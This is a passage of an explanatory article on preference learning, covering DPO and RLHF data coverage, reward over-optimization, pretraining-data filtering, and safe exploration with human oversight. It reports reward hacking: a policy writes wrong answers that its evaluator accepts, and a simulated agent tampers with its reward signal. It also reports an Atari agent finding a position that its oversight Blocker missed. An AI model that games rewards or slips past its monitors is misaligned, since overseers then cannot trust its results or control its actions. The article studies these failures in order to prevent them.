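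Their remedy is to add ties, pairs of equally good options that differ only in irrelevant features. Training treats each option as the winner half the time, which pushes the weight on the irrelevant difference toward zero. In *Selective Tie Learning*, Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026) found that the most useful ties are usually those on which the current model is most wrongly confident. They tested this on a small language model that recommended hotels, using test data in which irrelevant details such as the building's age now pointed to the wrong hotel. Adding 500 ties chosen this way gave 92.1 percent accuracy, compared with 74.6 percent for 500 random ties.

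Training on ties requires someone to know which differences are irrelevant, though. In a LessWrong discussion of *tie training can make dpo rlhf trained ais generalize better*, a commenter asks about cases where people can judge only whether an answer looks good after careful inspection. The person replying agrees that ties can't take a model beyond that standard. Ties also can't supply a missing penalty. They could teach the robot to ignore the van's color, but only a comparison with a winner and a loser can show that the weight on damage should be −7.

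Human preference data for language models have similar gaps. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) reports a test of reward models trained on 10,000 comparisons from each of four datasets. Two of the datasets produced models that were confident but did worse than those from a third dataset, because the comparisons in those two had weaker links to the test comparisons.

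### What a pretrained model brings

When the data leave a weight undetermined, the model still has to use some value for it. Under the Bradley–Terry model, each training step changes the weights $\theta$ in the direction

$$\nabla_\theta \log\sigma(\theta^\top x) = \big(1-\sigma(\theta^\top x)\big)\,x,$$

where $x$ is the winner's features minus the loser's. If the two trips do equal damage, the damage part of $x$ is 0 and that weight stays where it started.

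For language models, engineers usually build the reward model on top of a pretrained model, which has learned to predict enormous amounts of text. Zhu and colleagues describe the features $\phi$ as the pretrained model without its last layer. In practice, engineers often adjust the earlier layers too, but traces of the pretrained model remain. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) found systematic differences in values between reward models built on Meta's Llama and those built on Google's Gemma, including in experiments that controlled for the source and amount of preference data.

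Pretraining on text could help with coverage, because people have written about and condemned many acts that no demonstration dataset contains. No driver in the logs crossed a flower bed, but news reports, insurance claims and complaints from gardeners describe what happens when someone does.

A pretrained model could recognize unwanted behavior, in the sense that its features $\phi$ include something like damage, without the learned reward penalizing that behavior. To penalize it, the reward must also put a negative and large enough weight on damage.

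### Toxic text can make toxicity easier to remove

An experiment with offensive language shows the difference. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained versions of Olmo-1B, a small open language model, on a fixed amount of filtered web text plus varying amounts of posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abusive language. The 4chan posts made up between 0 and 25 percent of the data. They trained each version twice.

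The models that had seen more 4chan were better at detecting toxic text. Simple classifiers reading the model's internal activity also separated toxic from harmless statements slightly more accurately. But without further treatment, these models wrote more toxic text themselves. The table gives the average toxicity of their output on one set of test prompts, on a scale from 0 to 100:

| Treatment after pretraining | No 4chan | 10% 4chan |
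|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| Prompt asking for respectful output | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Fine-tuning on example answers | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| Training on preference comparisons | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |

Steering shifts the activity of 30 parts of the network away from a direction associated with toxicity while the model writes. Li and colleagues identified this direction using text that people had labeled as toxic or harmless. The forum posts therefore helped the model represent toxicity, but the disapproval of it came from the labels and the later training.

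They explain the effect by how networks store concepts. A network with more concepts than dimensions must overlap some of them, and in a toy model, concepts that were rare in the data overlapped more with the others. Removing a heavily overlapping concept damages its neighbors, so a model trained on plenty of toxic text can lose its toxicity with less damage to its other concepts.

Strong steering made both models worse at predicting ordinary text, especially the one trained on 4chan. A fairer comparison is between the 4chan model with medium steering and the clean model with strong steering, since they were about equally good at ordinary text. The 4chan model's toxicity was then 8.2 on these prompts, compared with 19.8 for the clean model, but it was slightly higher on a second set of prompts, at 14.3 compared with 13.3. The benefit also peaked at around 10 percent 4chan data. These are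 small models, and an abusive comment is easier to recognize from its words than a harmful plan is, so the result may not extend to other kinds of harm.

### Labeling harmful text or filtering it out

Another option is to keep the unwanted text and label it during pretraining. Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, scored the training text with a reward model and trained a language model to predict text given its score. Users can then request text of the kind that scored well. This method reduced unwanted output by up to a factor of ten, even with prompts designed to provoke it, and maintained performance on other tasks. It also worked much better than ordinary pretraining followed by fine-tuning with feedback, in which the model first learns the unwanted behavior and is then trained to avoid it.

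Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable by Design*, explain why a label can help. Without one, a model has to infer from the preceding text $c$ what kind of text $f$ it is continuing:

$$p(x\mid c) = \sum_f p(x\mid c,f)\,p(f\mid c).$$

A few abusive sentences in the prompt increase the probability that abuse comes next. With a label, the model uses $p(x\mid c,f)$ directly, so the prompt has less influence over the kind of text it writes. Castillo and colleagues replaced the earlier work's two labels with 844 for different topics and styles. They found that their 3-billion-parameter model kept following these labels under adversarial prompts that defeated other ways of steering comparable models.

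Korbak's thesis, *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024), compares labeling with filtering and three other methods. Labeling gave the best overall results, although filtering did better on a programming test.

The strongest recent evidence for filtering concerns dangerous knowledge. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) reports that removing text about biology with potential weapons uses left a model's general abilities intact. The model also resisted attempts to restore the knowledge through up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) used medical knowledge as a harmless stand-in. Removing individual words and word pieces worked better than removing whole documents, and with this method the largest models tested needed 7,000 times as much computation to learn about medicine.

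These results conflict with the 4chan experiment less than they might seem to, because the goals differ. Leaving weapon-making instructions out of the training data helps keep a model from assisting with weapons, but a reward model has to be able to identify damage in order to penalize it. However, Rathi and Radford found that they could still align the filtered models on medical topics, which suggests that later training can shape behavior in an area even when pretraining included little text about it.

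Filters can also be selective. *Towards Safer Pretraining* (2025) trains a classifier to distinguish pages that discuss a harmful subject from pages that are harmful themselves. A filter using it would keep a report about vandalized gardens but remove a post encouraging people to vandalize them. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) instead rewrites harmful passages to add context explaining the harm, which keeps the information and adds disapproval. Companies often combine methods. For example, the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes filtering harmful content before pretraining, then training a separate safety model and merging its behavior into the final model.

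Adding desirable text may help too. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) found that models trained on more positive writing about AI systems behaved better, and that the benefit lasted through later training.

### From recognizing damage to penalizing it

For the delivery company, pretraining could supply the feature that the drivers' logs lack. If the model already represents both crushed flowers and broken swings as damage, a few comparisons about flowers would also teach it to avoid damaging the playground.

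The size of the penalty is harder to learn from text. Reading may teach a model that people dislike ruined flower beds, but gardeners rarely mention in their letters how many minutes of delay would be acceptable to avoid them. If the reward model started with a penalty of 0.5 and customers compared only the road and the alley, the penalty would stay at 0.5. The garden would score 1.5 and the bridge 1.3, so a robot maximizing that reward would still drive over the flowers. Any penalty above 0.7 would prevent that at this gate, but the robot would need a larger one in a town with worse alternatives.

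## How do coverage gaps affect language models trained on preferences?

For a language model, the prompt corresponds to the depot gate, and each possible response corresponds to a route. Each row of preference data contains a prompt, two responses, and a person's choice between them. The responses come from a model that produces some kinds of responses more often than others, and training then pushes the policy toward responses that this model would rarely have written.

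### Where the recorded responses come from

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the standard procedure. Engineers first train a model to imitate example answers. This reference model generates pairs of responses, people choose between them, and a reward model is trained to predict the choices, usually under the Bradley–Terry model. Reinforcement learning then trains the language model, now called the policy, to get a high score from the reward model, minus a KL penalty for moving away from the reference model. Direct preference optimization (DPO) takes less compute and has no separate reward model. It trains the policy directly on the pairs, raising the probability of chosen responses relative to rejected ones.

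Many projects reuse responses that other models wrote, so the data fit the policy poorly from the start. *Rufus-Air* (2026), a recent training recipe, avoids this by keeping only the prompts from an older preference dataset and using an open reward model to score the policy's own responses. But that reward model was also trained on comparisons, which may not cover the policy's responses either.

Training moves the policy because the best policy under a reward $\hat r$ and a KL penalty of strength $\beta$ is

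$$\pi(y|x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)\, e^{\hat r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

*How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* (2026) describes the trained policy as an exponential tilt of the reference model. With $\beta = 0.1$, one extra point of reward multiplies a response's relative probability by $e^{10}$, or about 22,000. A response that the reference model writes once in 22,000 tries can become as common as its usual answer if it scores one point higher, even though the reward model's training data probably contained nothing like it.

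A language model gives every string of text some probability, so its support includes every possible response and the concentrability coefficient is finite. But the coefficient can be too large to be useful. If the reference model gives each token of a 20-token response a probability of 0.1, a policy that always writes that response has a coefficient of $10^{20}$.

### Reward over-optimization

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens as the policy moves away. Human labels were too expensive for this, so a large "gold" reward model stood in for people and labeled 100,000 comparisons. Gao and colleagues trained smaller reward models on these labels and optimized GPT-3-series policies against them. The smaller models' scores kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence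 from the starting policy, the gold score under reinforcement learning followed

$$R(d) = d\,(a - b\log d),$$

which peaks at $d = e^{a/b-1}$.

More comparisons gave better gold scores, but below about 2,000 comparisons the reward models barely beat chance. Using four times as many comparisons helped substantially, but repeating the same ones four times had no effect. The KL penalty had the same effect as stopping early, though Gao and colleagues warned that this result might depend on their settings. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same curve fits DPO and similar methods. How the curve depends on the amount of data is less clear. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that the 2022 experiments varied the dataset size but didn't produce a formula for its effect.

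More comparisons from the same source may not be enough. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, point out that a reward model usually can't represent human preferences exactly. With unlimited data it becomes the best approximation on the reference model's responses, which may be a bad one on the policy's responses. They correct for this by periodically retraining the reward model with a weight on each old comparison,

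$$w = \frac{\pi(y^+|x)\,\pi(y^-|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^+|x)\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^-|x)},$$

where $y^+$ is the chosen response and $y^-$ the rejected one. Comparisons between responses that the current policy might write then count for more. This needs no new labels, and it beat standard RLHF and DPO on a summarization task and a chatbot task. But it can only amplify comparisons that exist. If the policy has moved to a kind of response that is missing from the data, no weighting will supply a judgment of it.

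### When a single comparison misleads

Responses that appear in the data only once or twice can also cause trouble. *Sail into the Headwind* (Rashidinejad and Tian, 2024) distinguishes two cases.

Suppose the data compare response A with response B many times, and include a poor response C once, against A. If C is worth 1 less than A, it still has a 27 percent chance of winning that comparison. If it wins, training raises its probability as far as the model allows, as with the single question about the road and the alley. Rashidinejad and Tian call this Type I reward hacking. They prove that for datasets of any size there is a three-response problem on which DPO loses more than 0.15, with rewards between 0 and 1, at least 10 percent of the time. (The 10 percent is the 37 percent chance that the rare response turns up exactly once, multiplied by the 27 percent chance that it wins.)

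In Type II, C is the best response and the starting model already favors it, but C loses its only comparison by chance, so training makes a good model worse. The pessimistic methods discussed earlier don't prevent this, because they are guaranteed only to match the best behavior that the data cover, and here the good behavior is in the starting model.

Their remedy for Type I, POWER, optimizes the policy against the worst reward that fits the comparisons, much like the method of Zhan and colleagues. The practical version averages log-probabilities over the length of a response and adds a term that raises the probability of chosen responses. POWER finds the best policy in the hard Type I example but loses more than 0.2 in the Type II example.

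For Type II they let the preference labels change during training. Each label $l$ starts at 1 and moves toward the value $\bar l$ at which its pair would no longer affect the model:

$$l_{t+1} = (1-\gamma)\,l_t + \gamma\,\bar l_t.$$

When a pair is compared often, the model changes quickly, before the pair's label has moved far. The label of a rarely compared pair moves toward the model's prediction before the model has changed much, so the model roughly keeps its initial ranking of that pair.

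Rashidinejad and Tian tested the combination, POWER-DL, on versions of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3. These scores are from AlpacaEval 2, which measures how often a judge prefers a model's answers to those of GPT-4 Turbo, with a correction for length:

| Method | Others' responses, 7,000 pairs | Others' responses, 61,000 pairs | Own responses, first prompt set | Own responses, second prompt set |
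|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 8.0 | 4.8 | 33.4 | 33.4 |
| DPO | 18.5 | 22.5 | 40.9 | 44.2 |
| SimPO | 25.4 | 24.4 | 43.2 | 43.2 |
| POWER | 29.6 | 23.7 | 43.5 | 46.9 |
| POWER-DL | 31.5 | 27.0 | 47.2 | 49.0 |

POWER-DL led on 10 of the 12 measures across the paper's two main benchmarks. Changing the labels added between 2.0 and 3.6 points, which is fairly direct evidence that this part of the method helps. The rest of the lead is harder to attribute to coverage, because POWER-DL also averages over length. SimPO, a DPO variant without a reference model, does the same, and it beat DPO in three of the four columns.

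### Why DPO needs broader coverage than RLHF

DPO minimizes

$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y^+|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^+|x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y^-|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^-|x)}\right),$$

averaged over the recorded pairs. Early accounts treated this as equivalent to RLHF, since both aim at the same exponentially tilted policy. Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, prove that the two need different amounts of coverage.

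Their counterexample has three responses, and the reference model writes only the first two. Suppose it writes each half the time, and people's choices imply that the ideal probabilities are 75 and 25 percent. The DPO formula depends only on the ratio between these two probabilities, which should be 3 to 1. A policy with probabilities of 3, 1 and 96 percent has the same ratio, so it fits every comparison equally well, but it nearly always writes the third response, which nobody has judged.

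One might object that this takes advantage of an obvious freedom in the formula. Song and colleagues therefore also assume that DPO's implicit reward, $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ up to a known constant, is almost exactly right on the recorded responses. If it is too low by a small amount $e$ on both, the probability left over for the third response is

$$1 - e^{-e/\beta},$$

with the base of the exponential being the usual 2.718. For $\beta = 0.1$ and an error of 0.01, that is almost 10 percent. The KL divergence from the reference model is then infinite, even though DPO was derived to keep it small.

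RLHF avoids this because it samples responses from the current policy and applies the KL penalty to those. Song and colleagues call this an online method, but the only new data are the policy's own responses, with no new human judgments. If the learned reward stays between $-R$ and $R$, the policy's divergence from the reference model can't exceed $2R/\beta$. The reference model therefore needs to cover only policies within that distance, which Song and colleagues call local coverage. DPO needs global coverage, meaning coverage of every policy. In both cases the loss is at most proportional to

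$$C\sqrt{\varepsilon},$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the reward's mean squared error on the reference model's responses, and $C$ is the largest probability ratio among the policies that need covering.

Local coverage can still be a demanding requirement. With $R = 1$ and $\beta = 0.1$, the limit is 20 nats, which equals the larger of the two budgets in Cohen and colleagues' experiment. That budget was large enough for an agent to learn to say nothing. Song and colleagues acknowledge that a bounded divergence can still allow exponentially large probability ratios.

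To test whether the missing KL penalty explains the difference between DPO and full RLHF, Song and colleagues added one to DPO, computed on fresh samples from the policy. They called the method HyPO. On a summarization task with a 2.8-billion-parameter model, it raised the win rate from 44.4 to 50.5 percent and cut the KL divergence from 69 to 49. On general chat, it raised the AlpacaEval 2 score from 28.4 to 30.7. Its summarization win rate was still below that of full RLHF, so the missing penalty explains only part of the difference. Song and colleagues suggest that a separate reward model may also generalize better.

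Shared features can help either method generalize to responses that were not recorded. In a simulation with 100 responses described by 16 features, comparisons covered only the first 50. The best response was not among them, but both methods raised its probability. When every response had its own separate value instead, DPO raised the average probability of unrecorded responses even though the data contained no information about their quality.

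DPO can change the probability of an unrecorded response, since probabilities have to add up to 1. Suppose the chosen, rejected and unrecorded responses start at 20, 60 and 20 percent, and training multiplies the first by 1.65 and the second by 0.61. After rescaling to a total of 100 percent, the unrecorded response is at about 22 percent. So the theorem Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025) state in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, that DPO leaves this probability unchanged, can't hold in general.

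### Why a chi-squared penalty needs less coverage

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, keep the data fixed and change the penalty. They measure coverage by the average probability ratio,

$$C^\pi = \mathbb E_{\pi}\!\left[\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)}\right],$$

which equals the chi-squared divergence up to constants. If a reward model's typical error on the reference model's responses is $\epsilon$, its average error on the responses of a policy $\pi$ is at most about $\epsilon\sqrt{C^\pi}$. Subtracting a penalty of $\beta C^\pi$ leaves an overestimate of at most

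$$\epsilon\sqrt{C^\pi} - \beta C^\pi \;\le\; \frac{\epsilon^2}{4\beta},$$

however far the policy moves. The right-hand side no longer depends on the learned policy, so the data don't have to cover every policy the learner might choose. The penalty also makes the target policy look worse by $\beta C^{\pi^*}$, where $C^{\pi^*}$ is the target's own coefficient. This is why the guarantee depends on single-policy coverage.

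As responses get rarer, a KL penalty grows too slowly for this argument to work. When a response has a probability of 1 in 10,000, as the garden did under the imitator, the reward error can be as large as $100\epsilon$, but the KL penalty is only $9.2\beta$.

Huang and colleagues give an example with four responses. The reference model writes a safe response, worth 0.5, half the time. It writes each of two rare responses once in $2n$ tries, where $n$ is the number of comparisons. One rare response is worth 1 and the other 0, but the learner doesn't know which. The remaining response is worth 0. About 14 percent of large datasets contain neither rare response, so the learner has to guess which is the good one. Here is what happens for $n = 1{,}000$ if it guesses wrong:

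| Penalty | $\beta$ | Safe response | Overrated response | Loss compared with the safe response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL | 0.05 | 4% | 96% | 0.48 |
| KL, near its best setting | 0.15 | 94% | 3% | 0.03 |
| Chi-squared plus KL | 0.05 | 99% | 0.5% | 0.003 |

No method could reliably find the good rare response from these data. But the data cover the safe response well, and a learner with the stronger penalty does almost as well as one that always chooses it.

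The new method, χPO, changes one line of DPO's code, replacing $\log z$ with $z + \log z$, where $z = \pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. This limits how much training can multiply a response's probability. With rewards between 0 and 1 and $\beta = 0.05$, the limit is about 21, compared with 485 million for a KL penalty alone.

Huang and colleagues tested χPO on summarization with a 1-billion-parameter model, using GPT-4o to judge the summaries against a baseline:

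| $\beta$ | Passes through the data | χPO win rate | DPO win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

At the usual setting, in the first row, the difference is within the noise. But χPO fails much less badly when training goes on too long or the penalty is weak.

χPO's guarantee assumes that the reference model wrote the recorded responses. χPO also fails on Rashidinejad and Tian's hard examples, where this assumption need not hold. Their benchmark results fit the theory. On AlpacaEval 2, χPO scored well below DPO when other models had written the responses (11.1 and 13.2), but slightly above it when the starting model had written them (42.1 and 44.3).

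The guarantee also requires that a reward function explain people's choices. No reward function can explain them if people prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. The natural goal is then a policy that no other policy beats on average. Huang and colleagues prove that single-policy coverage is insufficient for this goal, as it was for several robots, because the data must also cover competing policies.

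### What rejected responses contribute

If negative examples were the main thing missing from preference data, worse rejected responses might be expected to help. Pan and colleagues tested this with DPO on an 8-billion-parameter model. A reward model sorted five responses to each prompt from best to worst, and they varied which ones served as chosen and rejected. The table gives AlpacaEval 2 scores for two sets of prompts:

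| Chosen | Rejected | Open Assistant 2 | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| (before DPO) | | 12.7 | 12.7 |
| Best | Worst | 20.9 | 36.5 |
| Best | High | 19.6 | 33.6 |
| High | Worst | 17.4 | 30.9 |
| Low | Worst | 15.2 | 25.8 |

Replacing the worst rejected response with a fairly good one reduced scores by at most 3 points, while using a lower-quality chosen response reduced them by up to 11. Widening only the gap in quality, with the chosen responses held fixed, raised scores by 0.8 to 1.4 points. *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (2025) likewise found several cases in which DPO did better with two randomly picked responses than with the best and worst of six.

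The explanation lies in the policy that minimizes the DPO loss. If $\pi_w$ is the distribution of chosen responses and $\pi_l$ that of rejected ones, and the two are independent given the prompt, Pan and colleagues show that this policy is

$$\pi(y|x) \propto \left(\frac{\pi_w(y|x)}{\pi_l(y|x)}\right)^{1/\beta}\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x).$$

Where chosen responses are rare, the ratio is already small, and making rejected responses more common there changes little. In the extreme case where the rejected responses are fresh samples from the current policy, DPO becomes almost the same as imitating the chosen responses. This version of DPO scored 37.6 on UltraFeedback, compared with 35.8 for plain imitation.

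So better examples of good answers are the more effective way to improve a model's ordinary answers. But this evidence is about copying good behavior, so it doesn't show that a reward model can do without negative data. The "worst" responses in these tests were weak answers to ordinary questions, and none of the benchmarks measured harm.

The formula shows why negative examples are useful. Suppose the reference model occasionally recommends mixing two cleaning products that together give off a toxic gas. If the data never include this advice, both $\pi_w$ and $\pi_l$ are zero and the ratio is undefined, so the comparisons don't determine how likely the advice should be. If the advice appears only among the rejected responses, the ratio is zero and so is the advice's ideal probability. Such an example could matter greatly for safety but barely change an average score.

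### How reward models fare with newer policies

Companies often pair a new policy with a reward model that somebody else trained earlier. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) evaluated more than 100 reward models by testing whether each gave the correct response the highest score of four. These results predicted well how useful a reward model would be for choosing the best of several finished responses, but they predicted performance in reinforcement learning less reliably. Reinforcement learning could produce much worse results when the reward model and the policy came from different model families, even if the reward model did well on the benchmark.

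Part of the difference may come from how far each method moves the policy from where it started. Picking the best of 16 responses moves it only 1.8 nats, by the formula that Gao and colleagues use, while reinforcement learning can move it much further. But the coverage of the comparisons can't fully explain the difference, because a model's family also determines the features it learned in pretraining.

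*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) trained language models against 13 reward models and also found that ordinary ranking accuracy was a limited guide to the result. Versions of the measure that accounted for which errors would harm the particular starting model usually predicted the result better. A company therefore needs to know which errors a reward model makes on the text the policy is likely to write, and a single accuracy score doesn't show this.

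The most direct test is to check the reward on the policy's own responses throughout training, which is easiest for questions with known answers. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) used a language model as the evaluator and continued training long after accuracy leveled off. Accuracy then collapsed while the reward kept rising, because the policy had learned to write wrong solutions that the evaluator accepted.

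A policy doesn't always learn to inflate its reward. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) tracked a calibrated judge over 100 training steps and 25,600 responses from a small model. The judge's average reward stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the model's true accuracy throughout, so the model never learned to inflate it. The run was fairly short, and a longer one might have ended differently.

In the experiment where training had collapsed, giving the evaluator the correct answers for 1 percent of the prompts kept training stable. Open-ended requests have no answer key, so a similar check would need new judgments of the policy's current responses. *The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026) uses feedback on the policy's own responses to improve the reward model, but that feedback comes from the training process, not from people.

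## How can exploratory data be collected without causing harm?

Collecting new judgments requires new behavior to judge. A chatbot can write a bad answer for a rater at little risk, because nobody acts on it. A delivery robot can find out what lies along the garden path by driving there, but each such trip earns 6 less reward than taking the road. In the earlier example with 50 equally common kinds of damage, it took about 225 failures to see them all. At 6 each, those failures would lose 1,350 in reward, as much as using the bridge would gain in 4,500 trips. The most informative records may therefore show acts that nobody should perform, and some acts are too harmful to perform even once.

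There are several ways around this, and they differ in what they can cover:

| Method | What it can cover | Main cost | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| People judge imagined behavior | Anything a world model can depict | Exploring enough to train the world model | The model's predictions hold where people haven't been |
| A person blocks dangerous actions | Bad actions that a robot attempts | Many hours of watching | The person sees the danger in time |
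| Engineers alter expert recordings | Small departures from what experts did | Little beyond computing | Engineers can already define a bad outcome |
| The robot tries things for real | What actually happens | Whatever damage the trials do | The damage is small and reversible |

### Asking people about imagined behavior

Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, proposed a method called ReQueST, in which people judge behavior that a computer has made up. It works as follows:

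1. Train a world model on recorded transitions, along with a model of likely starting states. Together they give the likelihood $p(\tau)$ of any trajectory $\tau$.
2. Use these models to synthesize trajectories that are worth asking about.
3. Have a person label each step as good, neutral or unsafe.
4. Train several neural networks on the labels and use their average as the reward model. Repeat from step 2 until the person is satisfied.
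5. Deploy a robot that plans its actions with the world model and the reward model.

In step 2, the computer looks for the trajectory

$$\tau_{\text{query}} = \arg\max_\tau\ J(\tau) + \lambda \log p(\tau).$$

The number $\lambda$ sets how realistic the trajectory has to be, and $J$ measures how useful a label would be. Reddy and colleagues use four versions of $J$, which favor different trajectories:

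- those on which the networks disagree most, because a label there is likely to change the reward model
- those with the highest predicted reward, which expose behavior that the reward model overrates
- those with the lowest predicted reward, which add unsafe behavior to the data
- those least like anything the person has already labeled

Searching for high predicted reward is especially useful if another system will optimize the reward later. Under the straight-line reward, the search would find the harmful shortcuts, including those through the garden and the playground, and the customer could label each one unsafe on a screen before any robot drove there.

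Reddy and colleagues tested ReQueST with simulated users, programs that took their labels from the true reward. In one task, an agent had to reach a goal in one corner of a square and avoid a trap in the opposite corner. It started next to the goal during training and near the trap during testing. Competing methods could get labels only for places that an agent had reached in training, so they learned nothing about the trap, and their agents failed 75 percent of the time. ReQueST's reward model recognized every unsafe state, and its agent never entered the trap.

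The task favored ReQueST, though, because Reddy and colleagues designed it so that $\lambda = 0$ would do best. This setting let a query put the agent anywhere in the square, even in places it couldn't have reached. In a car-racing game, where unrealistic images can be hard to judge, the best setting allowed only trajectories that were possible under the world model.

Reddy and colleagues trained their world model on random behavior, which may lead to unsafe states. They argue that this risk is tolerable because one world model can serve many tasks, and that engineers could instead use safe demonstrations and records of past failures. At the depot gate, random driving would send a quarter of the vans through the garden. But a world model trained only on the drivers' logs might produce a video in which driving through the garden does no damage, and the customer would reasonably approve the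 trip based on that video.

### Careful people can explore too

*Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback* (Rahtz, Varma et al., 2022) used real people in place of the random behavior and the simulated users. The agent had to eat three apples in a 3D arena, which it saw only through camera images. One apple was behind a gate that opened when the agent stepped on a button. In one version the arena had no walls, so the agent could fall off the edge.

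Twenty contractors spent 160 hours moving around the arena. They were told to explore it thoroughly and stay away from danger, rather than demonstrate how to eat apples. Their 15,000 trajectories trained the world model. Contractors spent another 10 hours judging 700 short imagined clips, drawing a curve for each one to show how good the situation was at every moment. About 94 percent of the human time therefore went into learning where actions lead, and the rest into learning what people want.

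The resulting agent ate two apples on average. An agent that acted at random ate one and fell off the edge in about half of its test episodes. A standard reinforcement learning agent with access to the true rewards ate all three, but it fell more than 900 times before it learned not to. Rahtz and colleagues report 3 to 20 times fewer unsafe events with ReQueST. Contractors accidentally caused all the falls during ReQueST's training, so more careful people could have brought the number close to zero.

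Rahtz and colleagues then removed every trajectory with an accident and repeated the process, including the human judgments. The agent was about as safe as before, even though its world model had never been trained on a fall. This worked because contractors gave low marks to moments when the agent was close to the edge, and careful explorers still go near edges. So an agent may be able to learn to avoid a harm from data that include situations close to it but not the harm itself.

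In some situations, however, there is no gradual transition from safe to unsafe. Rahtz and colleagues give the example of a robot holding a porcelain cup high above a stone floor, where the cup is safe until the robot opens its grip. They suggest practicing with plastic cups in the hope that the lesson carries over to porcelain. In other tasks, such as flying a helicopter, only a few experts can explore safely. The method also fails if people can't recognize the harm.

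The type of feedback made a large difference. When contractors used only the labels good, neutral and unsafe, the agent barely managed to eat one apple consistently. Only about 10 of the first 500 imagined clips showed the agent eating an apple, so the good behavior was the part with poor coverage. The curves in the more detailed feedback rewarded being near an apple, which would have made the agent stand beside one forever, so Rahtz and colleagues also wrote a bonus by hand for making an apple disappear.

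A second version of the arena tested whether the agent would tamper with its own reward. A standard agent's reward depended on the distance between two red blocks, and the agent learned to push the blocks apart and mostly ignored the apples. Only ReQueST could do the task, because people had judged contact with the blocks before the agent had a chance to touch them.

### Blocking an action before it happens

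When there is no world model, a person can watch a learning agent and stop it before it causes harm. *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) tested this on three Atari games. Whenever the agent chose an action the person considered catastrophic, the person replaced it with a safe one and the agent received a penalty. Each decision became a labeled example, so the data included bad actions that were never carried out. After about four and a half hours, a classifier called the Blocker had learned to imitate the person's decisions and took over.

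Agents caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game without oversight. With oversight, they caused none in Pong, where they were forbidden to move the paddle near the bottom of the screen, or in Space Invaders, where they were forbidden to shoot their own barriers. The Pong Blocker also kept other kinds of agents out of the forbidden zone, including one that had previously earned rewards for entering it.

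Penalties without blocking worked less well, because the agents never completely stopped causing catastrophes. In Pong, the probability that a trained agent would choose a forbidden action kept drifting between one in a billion and 0.3. Saunders and colleagues attribute this to forgetting, because once the agent stopped making the mistake, its recent experience no longer contained examples of it. So even a learner that has seen negative examples may need to keep seeing them.

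Blocking can fail, as it did in the game Road Runner. The Blocker was meant to stop the agent from losing a life on the first level, but agents can earn extra points by dying at the right moment and replaying part of that level. An early Blocker prevented this for 16 million frames. Then the agent moved along the very top of the screen to the right-hand corner and waited there for its enemy. The Blocker presumably missed this because the position looked different from the others. An agent that keeps searching for reward can find situations that the Blocker's training data doesn't cover.

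After Saunders and colleagues spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the 20,000 training labels, the death rate fell from one in every 500 frames to one in every 10,000. Deaths still occurred, but at a rate 50 times lower than without oversight.

The bigger obstacle is human time. Saunders and colleagues estimate it as

$$C = t_{\text{human}} \times \rho \times N_{\text{cat}},$$

where $t_{\text{human}}$ is the time that a person needs for each observation, $\rho$ is the number of observations for every attempted catastrophe, and $N_{\text{cat}}$ is the number of attempted catastrophes that the Blocker needs to learn from. In Pong these were 0.8 seconds, 166 and 120, for a total of about four hours. But once the agent had learned to avoid the forbidden zone, $\rho$ rose to about 100,000. Starting with an agent that competent would have required 110 days of watching to teach the same simple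 rule.

Saunders and colleagues suggest using agents that seek out catastrophes early, while someone is watching. They also suggest having agents ask for help only in unfamiliar situations, which saves time but requires a reliable way to recognize those situations.

Blocking works only if there is still time to act. Saunders and colleagues chose catastrophes that the agent could avoid at the last moment, and they slowed the games down to give the person time to intervene. Blocking also limits what the learner can infer. If a supervisor stops the robot at the garden turn, the logs record that the turn was wrong but not what would have happened next. The learner may then penalize the turn instead of the damage, as one of the faulty rewards did earlier. Saunders and colleagues propose asking people to explain what made the action catastrophic, which would help.

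More recent methods try to reduce the work people have to do. *UniIntervene++* (2026) trains an agent to decide when to step in, what correction to make and when to return control to the robot, while a person remains as a backup. It also describes an earlier method, RLIF, that treats the start of an intervention as a negative reward. People then don't have to supply nearly perfect corrections, because stepping in already provides useful data.

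### Altering recordings of experts

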